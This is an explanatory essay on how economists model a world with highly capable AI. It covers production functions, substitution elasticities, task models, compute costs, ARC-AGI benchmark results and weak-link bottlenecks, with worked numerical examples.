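# Economic analysis that assumes highly capable AI

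## What it means to assume a level of AI capability

Economists who study highly capable AI try to work out what would happen to output, wages, incomes and public policy if AI could do most or all of the work that people do now. The most concrete version of this assumption is that AI, with robots for the physical parts, could do any job a person can. Here, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) means AI with that ability, though many authors use the term for cognitive work alone. "Transformative AI" is a looser label for AI that changes the economy profoundly, whether or not it can do every human task.

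An answer to such a question is a conditional analysis. The economist assumes a level of AI capability and works out the consequences, leaving aside whether and when AI will reach that level. Bank regulators do much the same in a stress test. They might assume that house prices fall by a third, without forecasting that they will, and calculate which banks would run short of capital. Wossnig (2026) takes this approach in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, feeding a path of automation into a simulated economy and comparing how different taxes perform along it, without predicting how much automation there will be.

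A conditional result can still be correct even if AGI is decades away. A valid objection would be that the consequences don't follow from the assumption, or that the assumption is too vague to tell what follows.

### Four separate questions

The everyday question "what will AI do to the economy?" contains four others:

- What can AI do? This is its capability, and it does not depend on whether anyone uses it.
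- When will it be able to do that? An assumption or forecast about the date is a timeline.
- How much of the work that AI can do do people actually give it? This is diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy.
- What follows for output, wages and incomes?

People often answer one of these questions when asked another. An economist who is asked about AGI and wages and replies that hospitals take ten years to adopt new software has made a point about diffusion, possibly a very good one. Employment statistics are similarly ambiguous. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the research institute of the AI developer Anthropic, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) note that AI's effects on the labor market have so far been fairly muted. That is equally consistent with a world in which AI's effects stay small and a world at the very start of a large change.

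Even the standard measures of which jobs AI threatens mix capability with use. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of "AI exposure". Two track what workers do with particular chatbots, one relies on experts to judge which skills AI could replace in theory, and another uses ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness. The theoretical measures are systematically higher than those based on use, and the five disagree most about the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.

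Definitions can also confuse capability with its consequences. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024), a draft research agenda, separates proposed definitions of transformative AI that refer to the technology, such as the share of human tasks AI can do, from those that refer to output, such as growth of at least 30 percent a year. The output definitions are useful for recognizing a transformation once it has happened, but they are useless as a starting assumption, because an analysis that defines the technology by 30 percent growth has already assumed its effect on growth.

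### The economics behind the answers

Nearly every analysis of this kind starts from a production function, a formula that converts quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Take an imaginary economy with 100 workers (L) and 100 machines (K), and a formula that economists call the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

With A equal to 1, this economy makes 100 units of output a year. If one more worker joins and the number of machines stays the same, output rises to about 100.6. That extra 0.6 is the marginal product of labor, meaning what one more worker adds. In a competitive market the wage settles at about this level, because firms gain by hiring anyone who costs less than they add. The 100 workers therefore take home 60 of the 100 units, and the owners of the machines get the other 40. Workers' part of total income, here 60 percent, is the labor share. (Korinek and colleagues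 use the same 60 percent as their starting point for the real economy.)

The letter A stands for total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital. If a better way to organize the work raises A from 1 to 1.1, the same workers and machines make 110 units instead of 100.

Output and pay have to be analyzed separately because the average wage equals output per worker times the labor share. Suppose AI raises output per worker by 20 percent. The average wage still rises by 8 percent if the labor share falls from 60 to 54 percent, but it falls by 10 percent if the labor share falls to 45 percent.

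What moves the labor share? In the Cobb–Douglas economy, nothing does: however many machines it accumulates, workers keep their 60 percent. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) traces this to a built-in assumption about the elasticity of substitution (σ), a number for how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Formally, σ is the percentage by which firms change their ratio of machines to workers when the relative price of the two changes by one percent. Ordinary trucks and truck drivers have a low σ, since a second truck is little use without a second driver. Self-driving taxis and taxi drivers have a high one. Cobb–Douglas fixes σ at exactly 1, and economists who want to let it vary use a more general formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

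Y = A × [0.4 × K^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.6 × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Starting from the same 100 workers and 100 machines, here is what happens when the number of machines rises tenfold and nothing else changes:

| Case | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 0.60 | 60% |
| σ = 0.5 | 156 | 1.46 | 94% |
| σ = 1 | 251 | 1.51 | 60% |
| σ = 2 | 348 | 1.12 | 32% |

When σ is 0.5, output can never exceed 167, even with a billion machines. Labor is then a weak link, or bottleneck, which is an essential input that limits output however plentiful the other inputs become. This is good for workers, who collect almost all the income. When σ is 2, machines substitute for workers much more easily, and output more than triples. Workers' share of output falls by nearly half, but their wage still almost doubles.

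The labor share can fall while the wage rises, but only if AI does not substitute too easily for labor. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy with ordinary capital, labor and AI capital. In that model, more AI lowers the labor share if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and AI exceeds 1, but it lowers the wage only if σ exceeds about 3.

Past estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor don't settle which value to assume for highly capable AI. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cites a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the US economy, which would put workers in the part of the table where they fare well. That range describes past machines, which could do only some of what people do, and there is no particular reason to expect it to hold if machines can do all of it.

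In the task model, output comes from many tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history, and each task goes to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine. If a lawyer charges $200 to review a contract and an AI system needs $20 of compute (the chips and energy it runs on), the firm uses the AI. If a chip shortage raised the AI's cost to $250, the firm would go back to the lawyer, even though the AI would be just as capable.

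Here the elasticity of substitution is between tasks. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) sets it below 1, so the tasks AI cannot do still limit total output however productive the automated ones become. Korinek and colleagues choose 0.5, while noting that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Assuming a level of AI capability then means specifying exactly which tasks machines can do, and for AGI that is every task.

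Task models also separate automation, in which AI does a task in place of a worker, from augmentation, in which AI helps the worker do it. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, the two add the same amount to TFP if they cut the cost of a task equally, but they differ in who gets paid. When AI automates a contract review, all the money the firm used to pay the lawyer for that work goes to the owners of capital, even if the firm saves only a few dollars.

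One worked example from Korinek and colleagues shows how the four questions stay apart inside a single calculation. They suppose that by the start of 2030 AI affects 30 percent of the economy's tasks (weighted by what workers earn for them), that firms use it in 40 percent of the cases where those tasks come up, and that it cuts the cost of each such case by 0.45 log points, or about 36 percent. Labor's 60 percent share of income converts this into a gain for the whole economy:

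0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

TFP rises by about 3 percent. The 0.30 and 0.45 describe what AI can do, the 0.40 describes its diffusion, and the timeline appears only in the label "2030". Someone who accepts the capability but expects every firm to use it everywhere would replace 0.40 with 1 and get about 8 percent. Someone who expects it all ten years later would change only the label. The formula is an approximation for fairly small changes, so it is unsuitable for AGI. Korinek and colleagues use exact solutions for larger changes.

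*AI and jobs* points out that the production-function models it reviews leave out the demand side, meaning who buys the output and with what income.

### From narrow AI to "geniuses in a data center"

Economists have used these tools on machines for decades, but organized work on AI is recent. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a large American research network, held its first conference on the economics of AI on September 13 and 14, 2017. The papers came out in May 2019 in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019). The volume dealt mostly with narrow AI, meaning systems that did one kind of task well. But at the conference, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described the brain as a computer made of meat, with "no magic there", and doubted that people could do much that computers would not eventually do.

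Eight years later the organizers made that possibility the assignment. On September 18 and 19, 2025, the NBER held a workshop on transformative AI at Stanford University, which the economists Ajay Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek organized. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, reprint the opening charge. Brynjolfsson asked the authors to "suspend disbelief", to assume that a far more powerful technology exists, and to think through what it would mean for their own field. As one description of it he offered a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic: a "country of geniuses in a data center". That means millions of AI systems that match or beat the world's best minds in virtually all cognitive fields, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. (The phrase leaves out robots, so it assumes less than AGI in the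 sense used here.)

Some authors took the request for conditional analysis literally. Pascual Restrepo's paper starts from an economy with AGI and derives what human work would earn in the long run. Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb modeled what happens when anyone can summon a genius on demand. But Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI testing organization METR, observed that about half of the papers in effect analyzed AI as it already exists. An author can easily slip from one to the other. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre, for instance, studied which American workers could adapt if AI displaced them, and counted 7.2 million who are highly exposed and have little capacity to adapt. That count is useful, but it concerns today's occupations. In an economy where AI can do every job, it would no longer make sense to advise workers to move to a less exposed occupation.

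### Why economists resist the hypothetical

The most obvious reason not to assume highly capable AI is doubt that it is coming. Many of the boldest predictions come from people who run AI companies, and an economist may reasonably not want to base a research program on claims from people with a commercial interest in them. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek concede that both the timing and the feasibility are uncertain, but argue that a "non-zero probability scenario" with such large implications deserves rigorous study. Korinek makes a similar argument in the NBER essay *The Economics of Transformative AI*, which shares its title with the conference volume, saying that the potential consequences are so significant that economists need to analyze them, whoever turns out to be right about the timing.

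"Non-zero" is too weak. The probability that a large asteroid hits the Earth this decade is also non-zero, and that doesn't make it a priority for economists. The argument needs a probability high enough to worry about. Cunningham gives a probability of more than 10 percent that AI will exceed human performance on virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years. That makes a strong case for having some economists work on the question, and the case would still be strong if the probability were considerably lower.

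The best objection is probably that modern economics gets much of its credibility from data, and there are no data from an economy with AGI. Nela Richardson, chief economist of the payroll company ADP, has described much of the public debate about even present-day AI's effect on employment as "guesswork", according to Lichtenberg. Economists modeling an economy with AGI have to take their parameters from economies they have observed, and the trouble with σ shows how badly that can go. Conditional analysis can still show which parameters the answer depends on, and what would have to be true for wages to fall. This is useful but much more modest than an estimate, and a reader who sees "15 percent growth" in a model's output can easily mistake the conditional result for an estimate.

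It is wrong, or at least premature, to conclude that economics would have nothing to say if AI could do everything, as some economists suspect. Economics studies how societies allocate scarce resources, and land, energy and compute would still be scarce even if labor were abundant. It would matter enormously who owned them. Governments that now rely largely on taxes on wages would also need another source of revenue, which is the subject of Korinek and Lee Lockwood's paper in the same volume.

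Embarrassment also discourages economists from taking up the subject. In *Economists, mobilize*, Joel Becker, a former economist who now works with Cunningham, urges the profession to engage and thinks it is worth doing even if it means "colleagues thinking you're a crank." Becker reports knowing tenured professors in leading departments who privately agree. If so, part of the profession's apparent skepticism is silence, and each economist who keeps quiet makes others a little more nervous about speaking. Becker also dismisses detailed studies of earlier AI as beside the point, which goes too far. Estimates of diffusion come from those studies, and a conditional analysis that moves from capability to consequences without them skips the question of how AI spreads through the economy.

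The embarrassment, at least, has since faded. In July 2026 the organizers of the NBER workshop and Cunningham released a short statement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). It warns that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. More than 200 economists and AI researchers initially signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, and within days the number was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Daron Acemoglu of MIT, long a prominent skeptic about AI's effect on productivity, also signed.

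Signing the statement commits nobody to a probability, because its claims are mostly hedged with "may" and "could". The sharpest public criticism came from John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, who, as Axios reports, granted that AI might have big effects and carry risks. He objected to the statement's call for policymakers to steer the technology before they have any idea what they are doing, and said he was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. Korinek argues that societies had decades to adapt to steam but may get only a few years this time, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". They disagree about when to act, but neither position is a reason to delay working out what would happen.

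## State what the AI can do, and set today's limits apart

The first step in a conditional analysis is to write down what the AI can do. "Suppose we had AGI" is too short. One economist hears a very good chatbot, another hears a robot plumber, and they can argue about wages for an hour without noticing. A usable assumption answers five questions:

1. Which tasks can the AI do? In particular, do they include physical work, or only work that a person could do at a computer?
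2. How well does it do them? Matching the median worker is a much lower standard than matching the best specialist, and the rate of serious mistakes can matter more than the average quality.
3. What does it cost? The useful figure is the price of the compute that replaces an hour of a person's work, plus the robot if the work needs one.
4. How much of it is there? Chips are finite, so at any moment AI can supply only so many workers' worth of output.
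5. How much human supervision does it need? This means the minutes a person spends instructing, checking and repairing for each hour's worth of AI work.

Here is an invented example. AI can do all the work that people now do at a computer, at the level of an experienced worker, but it can't do physical work. The compute needed to do an hour's worth of a person's work costs $5. There is enough compute to match the output of 20 million full-time workers. A person paid $60 an hour spends three minutes checking each hour's worth of the AI's work.

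The three minutes of human checking add $3 to each hour of AI work, so the full cost is $8 an hour. If compute became free, the $3 would remain, and 20 million AI workers would still need a million human checkers. An analyst who sets the checking time to zero is assuming that this work needs no people at all, which is a much bigger assumption than cheaper chips.

Economic analyses can easily leave out the quantity of AI, which can change the answer by orders of magnitude. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations per second and that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18, so the computers have the processing power of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, instead starts with 100 million AGI workers, one for each high-end AI chip likely to exist in 2030, and doubles the number every year.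 Part of the gap comes from the chips that companies will build by 2030, and the rest from Cunningham's assumption that one chip can do one person's work. Adding 100,000 workers would barely change US labor statistics, while 100 million would equal more than half the current US workforce.

### Definitions that are too vague or too narrow

OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition is hard to use as an assumption, even though it sounds like an economist's.

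"Most work" could mean most tasks, most hours or most pay. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, report an estimate by the growth economist Charles Jones that cognitive labor accounts for roughly a third of GDP. If all labor receives 60 percent of GDP, cognitive work earns about 55 percent of all pay. An AI that could do all cognitive work but no physical work could therefore do most work as measured by pay, but it might well fall short as measured by hours, because desk jobs tend to pay more per hour.

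The work that counts as "economically valuable" also changes as technology spreads. In 1800 most American workers farmed, and machines now do most of that work. If AGI were defined by the work that was valuable in 1800, tractors and combine harvesters would come close to meeting the definition.

The word "most" also causes trouble, because the remaining tasks can hold back everything else (the weak links of the previous section). The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that polls experts about the future, described a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 to economists, who expected only moderately faster growth from it. This puzzles Cunningham, who also counts physical work as part of AGI and considers the scenario close to AGI. But in the scenario AI surpasses people in "most" cognitive and physical tasks, and some of the disagreement may be about that word. The survey is much better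 where it describes things that one could check, such as robots that can find their way around any home in the world.

Benchmarks specify tasks exactly, but they cover very few. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on it in one of two test setups. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, called this a major milestone in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, but said it was not claiming that the model is AGI, because the games are closed-ended and much simpler than the real world. EconoTimes (2026) adds that the score leaves open whether Astra meets OpenAI's own standard about economic work. An economic model needs a figure such as the share of a hospital's tasks that AI could do, and nobody can derive that from a score on these games.

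### What AI can do and what is worth giving to it

Even a precise statement of capability leaves open how much work AI would get. Restrepo's model keeps the two apart with one equation. For any kind of work ω, the amount that gets done is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) / α(ω)

Here L is the human labor used in the work, Q is the compute used, and α is the amount of compute needed to replace one unit of human labor. If α is infinite, AI cannot do the work. Restrepo defines AGI as the state in which α is finite, though possibly very large, for every kind of work.

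Suppose an economy already has AGI, and that replacing an hour of bookkeeping takes 10 units of compute while replacing an hour of looking after toddlers takes 2,000. People do either job for $30 an hour. At 10 cents a unit, AI does the bookkeeping for $1 an hour, but using it to look after toddlers would cost $200, so people keep that job. When the price falls to 1 cent a unit, AI can look after toddlers for $20 an hour and takes over that job too.

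The price of compute in this example depends on the compute's most valuable other use, because compute used to look after toddlers cannot also be used to design a fusion reactor. This is why Restrepo says that AGI makes it feasible, but not efficient, to automate everything.

For physical work, Restrepo suggests reading Q as a bundle of compute and energy, because he assumes computers can control whatever machines the work requires. That leaves out the cost of the machines. A robot that needs replacing every two years may cost far more than the chips that run it. An analyst who assumes AGI in the full sense should therefore include the robot in α.

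Restrepo calls a transition "algorithm-binding" if compute is plentiful, so that AI takes over each kind of work as soon as somebody works out how to automate it. In a "compute-binding" transition, the know-how comes first, and people keep doing the work until there is enough compute to make the switch worthwhile. AGI could then exist for years while most people kept the same jobs as before.

ARC-AGI-3 offers a small real example. The run in which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they finished. The same money would have paid people to finish more than 1,000 games, far more than the test contains. The AI could do the work, and at that price it would still have made sense to hire people. (Nobody needs the games played, of course, and the price of a given level of AI performance tends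 to fall quickly.)

### Three kinds of limit

It helps to sort objections to AGI scenarios before answering them. Some describe limits of present systems, such as making up facts or losing track of long projects. Assuming highly capable AI removes these limits, but other obstacles may remain. The compute may be too expensive, firms may take years to reorganize, or a statute may require a licensed human. Some people may also prefer a human provider, even if the AI is cheap, legal and just as good.

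One way to sort an objection is to assume that the AI's work is as good as a capable person's. If the objection no longer holds, it was about the limits of a present system. If it still holds, the next question is whether a lower price, more time or a new law would remove it. If none of them would, the objection probably expresses a preference. Real objections often combine more than one of these kinds, as the following three do.

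The objection that AI won't replace auditors because it invents figures no longer applies if we assume the AI makes no more mistakes than a good auditor. The person making it may have other reasons in mind, though. The law may require a licensed auditor to sign the accounts, and investors may want somebody they can sue. Those reasons still apply, but they protect less human work than they seem to. A rule about who signs doesn't determine who does the audit, so one person might sign a hundred audits that AI had done. The amount of human work left depends on how long the signer spends on each, which is the supervision item on the checklist.

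AGI could speed up medicine even if some clinical trials still took years. Most of the work of developing a drug is labor that AGI could do, including designing the molecule, writing the trial protocol, finding the patients and analyzing the data. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who thinks AI may cut the time it takes to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. They also mention trials as a stage that could hold back the whole process of discovery. Learning whether a drug helps people live five years longer takes at least five years. Regulators could accept earlier evidence instead of waiting that long, and companies could test many more drugs at once if enough patients volunteered.

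This example also qualifies one of Cunningham's replies to skeptics, which is that if AI and people are interchangeable, any bottleneck must mean that AGI has not arrived yet. That is correct for bottlenecks in human labor, but a five-year wait, land or energy can still be a bottleneck after AGI arrives. Cunningham acknowledges this for fixed inputs elsewhere in the essay.

Some people who say they will always want a human therapist expect a human to give better therapy, and their objection disappears once the AI is as good. Restrepo goes further and asks the reader to imagine an AI with the skill of the world's best therapists, available at any hour and never tired. Enough compute might make up for whatever the "human touch" adds, so Restrepo represents it as a high compute requirement, α. This works for clients who care about results, but not for somebody who wants to talk about grief with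 a person who has also lost a parent. No amount of compute would satisfy that client, so α would be infinite, which Restrepo's definition of AGI rules out. The analysis needs to treat such a preference separately, because it affects what people earn even if it has little effect on the output of everything else.

### How today's limits slip in

When the economists met at Stanford in September 2025, they could fairly have cited ARC-AGI as a test that AI had not solved. The AI researcher François Chollet devised it to measure how well a system copes with problems it has never seen. In ARC-AGI-2, the version then current, the solver sees a few examples of colored grids changing according to a hidden rule and must apply the rule to a new grid. People can do this without training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each task. The best entry in that year's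 contest, which closed in November, scored 24 percent. In December the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6 percent.

A year later, the limit was gone. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25 percent with an open-source system that can run offline.

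Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games that followed in March 2026, depend on which of two test setups is used. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations. On the Standard harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in July, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in November. With the Provider Adapter, the two Astra models scored 99.9 and 100 percent. Many reports compared the 7.8 with the 99.9, although the two scores came from different setups. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this error and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had made it too. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in two months, is still large.

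ARC Prize designed the test and still misjudged which limit would last. Before the launch, it expected that AI might solve the games but would need many more moves than people. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels.

The fact that AI has overcome one limit doesn't show that it will overcome the others. AI probably improves faster on benchmarks than in ordinary work, because benchmarks have clear scores that developers can aim for, and solving a colored-grid puzzle is very different from working on a building site. But anyone who had built "AI can't handle unfamiliar problems" into a model of the 2030s as a fixed feature would have had to justify that assumption within about a year.

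In economic models such limits are harder to spot, because they usually take the form of a parameter. Most models don't label them, but Agrawal, McHale and Oettl do. They treat human judgment as "indispensable" in science, and their model has AI augmenting scientists. Their footnotes say that they expect judgment to remain hard for AI for perhaps ten years, that they don't rule out AI acquiring it after that, and that a true AGI would have it. A reader can therefore tell when their results would stop applying.

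The best-known small estimate of AI's effect dates from 2024, though the journal version came out a year later. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated the gain in TFP over ten years by multiplying a few measured quantities. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, break the calculation into four factors and then redo it with their own reading of the evidence:

| Factor | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
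|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 0.199 | 0.60 |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Average saving in labor costs | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Labor share, adjusted for exposure | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Acemoglu's 0.199 comes from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, which counted a task as exposed if language models could greatly reduce the time it takes. The 0.23 comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated the share of computer vision tasks in which US firms would save money by using AI at current costs. Multiplying the two gives the share of the economy that AI affects, which is less than 5 percent. The 0.27 is the average result of two experiments, in which ChatGPT raised analysts' productivity by 40 percent and an AI assistant raised that of customer service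 workers by 14 percent. The 0.57 converts savings on labor into savings on total cost.

The first three of these numbers describe AI as it was in about 2023. Aghion and Bunel object most strongly to the 0.23, because holding it constant for ten years assumes that AI will not get cheaper. If the cost of computing keeps falling by 22 percent a year, AI will be cost-effective in about half of the exposed tasks after a decade, or about 80 percent of them if the cost falls by 50 percent a year. They also point out that computer vision may be a poor guide to generative AI.

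Their other changes matter at least as much. They measure exposure with a study that compares AI with the abilities a job requires and finds about 60 percent of US work exposed. For the savings, they add an experiment in which programmers gained 56 percent, and they replace the first month's 14 percent gain in customer service with the gain after several months, about 25 percent. Exposure triples, the share of tasks where AI pays roughly doubles, and the savings rise by half, which together make the answer almost ten times as large. The choice of exposure study contributes most to the increase, and the previous section's comparison of exposure measures suggests that this choice is far from settled. Aghion and Bunel's full range, from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, extends down to Acemoglu's figure.

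Most later estimates are closer to theirs. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, project gains for 65 US industries and estimate up to 0.9 points of TFP growth a year. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that the same accounting method yields 0.7 to 1.8 points with data from Anthropic's Economic Index.

Despite their differences, Acemoglu's analysis and Aghion and Bunel's both treat AI as a one-time shock that spreads. Some set of tasks becomes cheaper by some amount, growth is higher while firms adopt the technology, and then growth returns to normal. Aghion and Bunel say outright that the gain is transitory. They compare its size with the gains from electricity, which added about 1.3 points a year to productivity growth in Europe in the 1920s, and information technology, which added about 0.8 in the United States from 1996 to 2007.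 In their task calculation, AI becomes cheaper over the decade, but the set of tasks it can do stays the same.

Putting in bigger numbers cannot fix this. Suppose every task is exposed, AI is profitable in all of them, and it costs nothing, so the first three factors all equal 1. The gain is then 57 percent, or about 4.6 percent a year for ten years. That is the maximum however capable AI becomes, because the calculation uses a formula for small changes and leaves out everything else that AGI might alter, such as the number of AI workers or the pace of scientific discovery.

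In Acemoglu's defense, the paper forecasts ten years and does not describe AGI. A forecaster should start from the available evidence, and Acemoglu leaves out revolutionary effects on science because they "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame" (quoted in Agrawal, McHale and Oettl). Aghion and Bunel also say they left out AI's effect on the production of ideas, which they think could raise growth permanently. It is a mistake, though, to answer a question about AGI with the 0.07-point figure.

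This defense has limits, however. A ten-year forecast made in 2024 has to include some view of what AI will be able to do in 2030, and assuming that AI will stay as it was in 2023 is a fairly bold one.

### Costs and delays that capability does not remove

The opposite error is to assume that if AI can do every job, it does every job. This requires compute to be nearly free and adoption to be immediate, and neither follows from the definition of AGI.

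Electricity is the standard warning about delay. Aghion and Bunel recount that its productivity gains took about thirty years to arrive. Early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with the machines lined up along one central rotating shaft. The gains came in the 1910s, when small motors let each machine run on its own and factories could rearrange the floor. AGI would probably shorten such a delay, since it could do the work of redesigning a factory. But an owner whose old machines were paid for and still running might reasonably wait for them to wear out.

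It is better to treat the speed of adoption as a separate assumption. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* does this with slow, medium and fast scenarios. In highly exposed countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, the projected gain in labor productivity ranges from 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year. Readers who expect firms to adopt AI slowly can see how much that lowers the projected gain.

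Cunningham argues that even very slow adoption would not matter much under AGI. Suppose the economy's potential output doubles every year, while actual output closes only 3.5 percent of the gap each year, a half-life of 20 years. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level, and actual output has more than doubled because even 3.5 percent of such a wide gap is a large amount. Before long, actual output is nearly doubling every year. Cunningham thinks the same reasoning applies to regulation, because the reward for getting around a rule grows with the gap.

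The arithmetic is right, and it is a good reason not to treat slow adoption as a complete answer to AGI. The doubtful assumption is that the economy closes the same percentage of the gap each year, however wide the gap becomes. In the fifth year, the economy would have to add slightly more output than it produced in total at the start. Firms might manage this if robots can build factories, power plants and more robots fast enough, but that is a further assumption and belongs on the checklist with the others.

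## Model an economy where some work still needs people

Suppose AI can do most, perhaps nearly all, of the work people do now, but a few essential tasks still need a person, such as sitting with a confused patient through the night or rewiring an old house. Those tasks are then the weak links that limit total output.

### Why the scarcest task sets a ceiling

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have built a detailed model of such an economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine tasks with the same kind of CES formula that the first section used for workers and machines. If all tasks are equally important, it is

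Y = [Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + … + Yₙ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y₁ is the quantity of task 1, and so on. Either machines or people can do a task:

Yᵢ = (machine productivity × machines) + (human productivity × workers)

The plus sign makes a machine a perfect substitute for a person within a task. Between tasks, σ is below 1.

The formula is easiest to read when σ is 0.5, because the inner exponent is then −1:

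Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Yₙ)

Suppose a firm has four tasks and a quantity of 40 for each. Its output is 1/(4/40), or 10. If machines can do the first task in unlimited quantities, the term 1/Y₁ drops to zero and output rises to 13.3. With two unlimited tasks, output is 20, and with three it is 40. Output can't rise further while the quantity of the fourth task stays at 40. The same ceiling exists for every σ below 1, because a negative exponent turns an infinite quantity into zero.

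Computer scientists know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law. If a program spends a third of its running time on one step, making that step instantaneous lets the program run only 1.5 times as fast.

The list of tasks never changes in this model. For example, tilling soil with a tractor instead of by hand is a new way to do the same task. Jones and Tonetti chose this approach partly because adding another essential task to the formula could easily reduce output.

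### What infinite productivity is worth

The gain from making some tasks infinitely productive depends on only two numbers, σ and the tasks' share of total costs before the change, s. It takes three steps to derive:

1. In a competitive economy, a group of tasks with cost share s contributes a fraction s of the sum in the square brackets. The other tasks contribute 1 − s.
2. When the first group becomes infinitely productive, its contribution falls to zero, and the sum shrinks to 1 − s times its old value.
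3. Raising this to the outer power, σ/(σ−1), gives the ratio of new output to old output:

Gain = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, and Jones and Tonetti put cognitive labor at about a third. The last row of the table shows what would happen if AI took over tasks that make up 95 percent of costs.

| Infinitely productive tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
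| Software (s = 2%) | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work (s = 1/3) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of all tasks (s = 95%) | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Unlimited free software would make the country only about 1 to 6 percent richer. The history of computing makes such a small gain plausible. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its owner is obviously not 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

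The choice of σ matters more as AI takes over more of the economy. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They cite estimates of about 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity between capital and labor, which in their model is an upper limit for σ because firms can also respond to prices by changing which tasks they give to machines. They also note that the share of US business income going to computers rose to about 4.3 percent in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. With σ above 1, the share should have risen. These data are decent evidence about ordinary computers, but they mostly predate the boom in spending on AI chips.

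Small changes in the assumptions can also offset each other, which hides how much the result depends on them. In the published version of Jones's essay, AI replaces all cognitive labor and raises GDP by 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published it. The table also shows 19 percent, but in the published version cognitive labor makes up half of all inputs. With a share of one half, the formula gives 19 percent only if σ is 0.2, whereas output would double if σ were 0.5.

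The formula also holds everything else fixed, so it leaves out the people whose work AI has taken, who in reality would look for other work. If cognitive labor earns a third of GDP, physical labor earns about another third, so the number of people available for physical work would roughly double. If the new workers were all as good at it as the existing ones, output would rise by about 48 percent instead of 19, with σ at 0.3 and no additional machines. Few accountants could quickly become good electricians, so the increase in the first years would probably be closer to 19 percent. Jones and Tonetti's full model does let workers move, and automation raises output there partly by putting more people on fewer tasks.

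### "Almost all" and "all" are different hypotheses

A 3.6-fold increase in output is a large gain, equal to about 65 years of growth at the usual American rate of 2 percent a year. But it is surprisingly small for an AI that does 95 percent of tasks infinitely well, and getting closer to 100 percent helps less than one might expect. With σ at 0.3, the gain is about 7-fold if AI does 99 percent of tasks and 19-fold if it does 99.9 percent.

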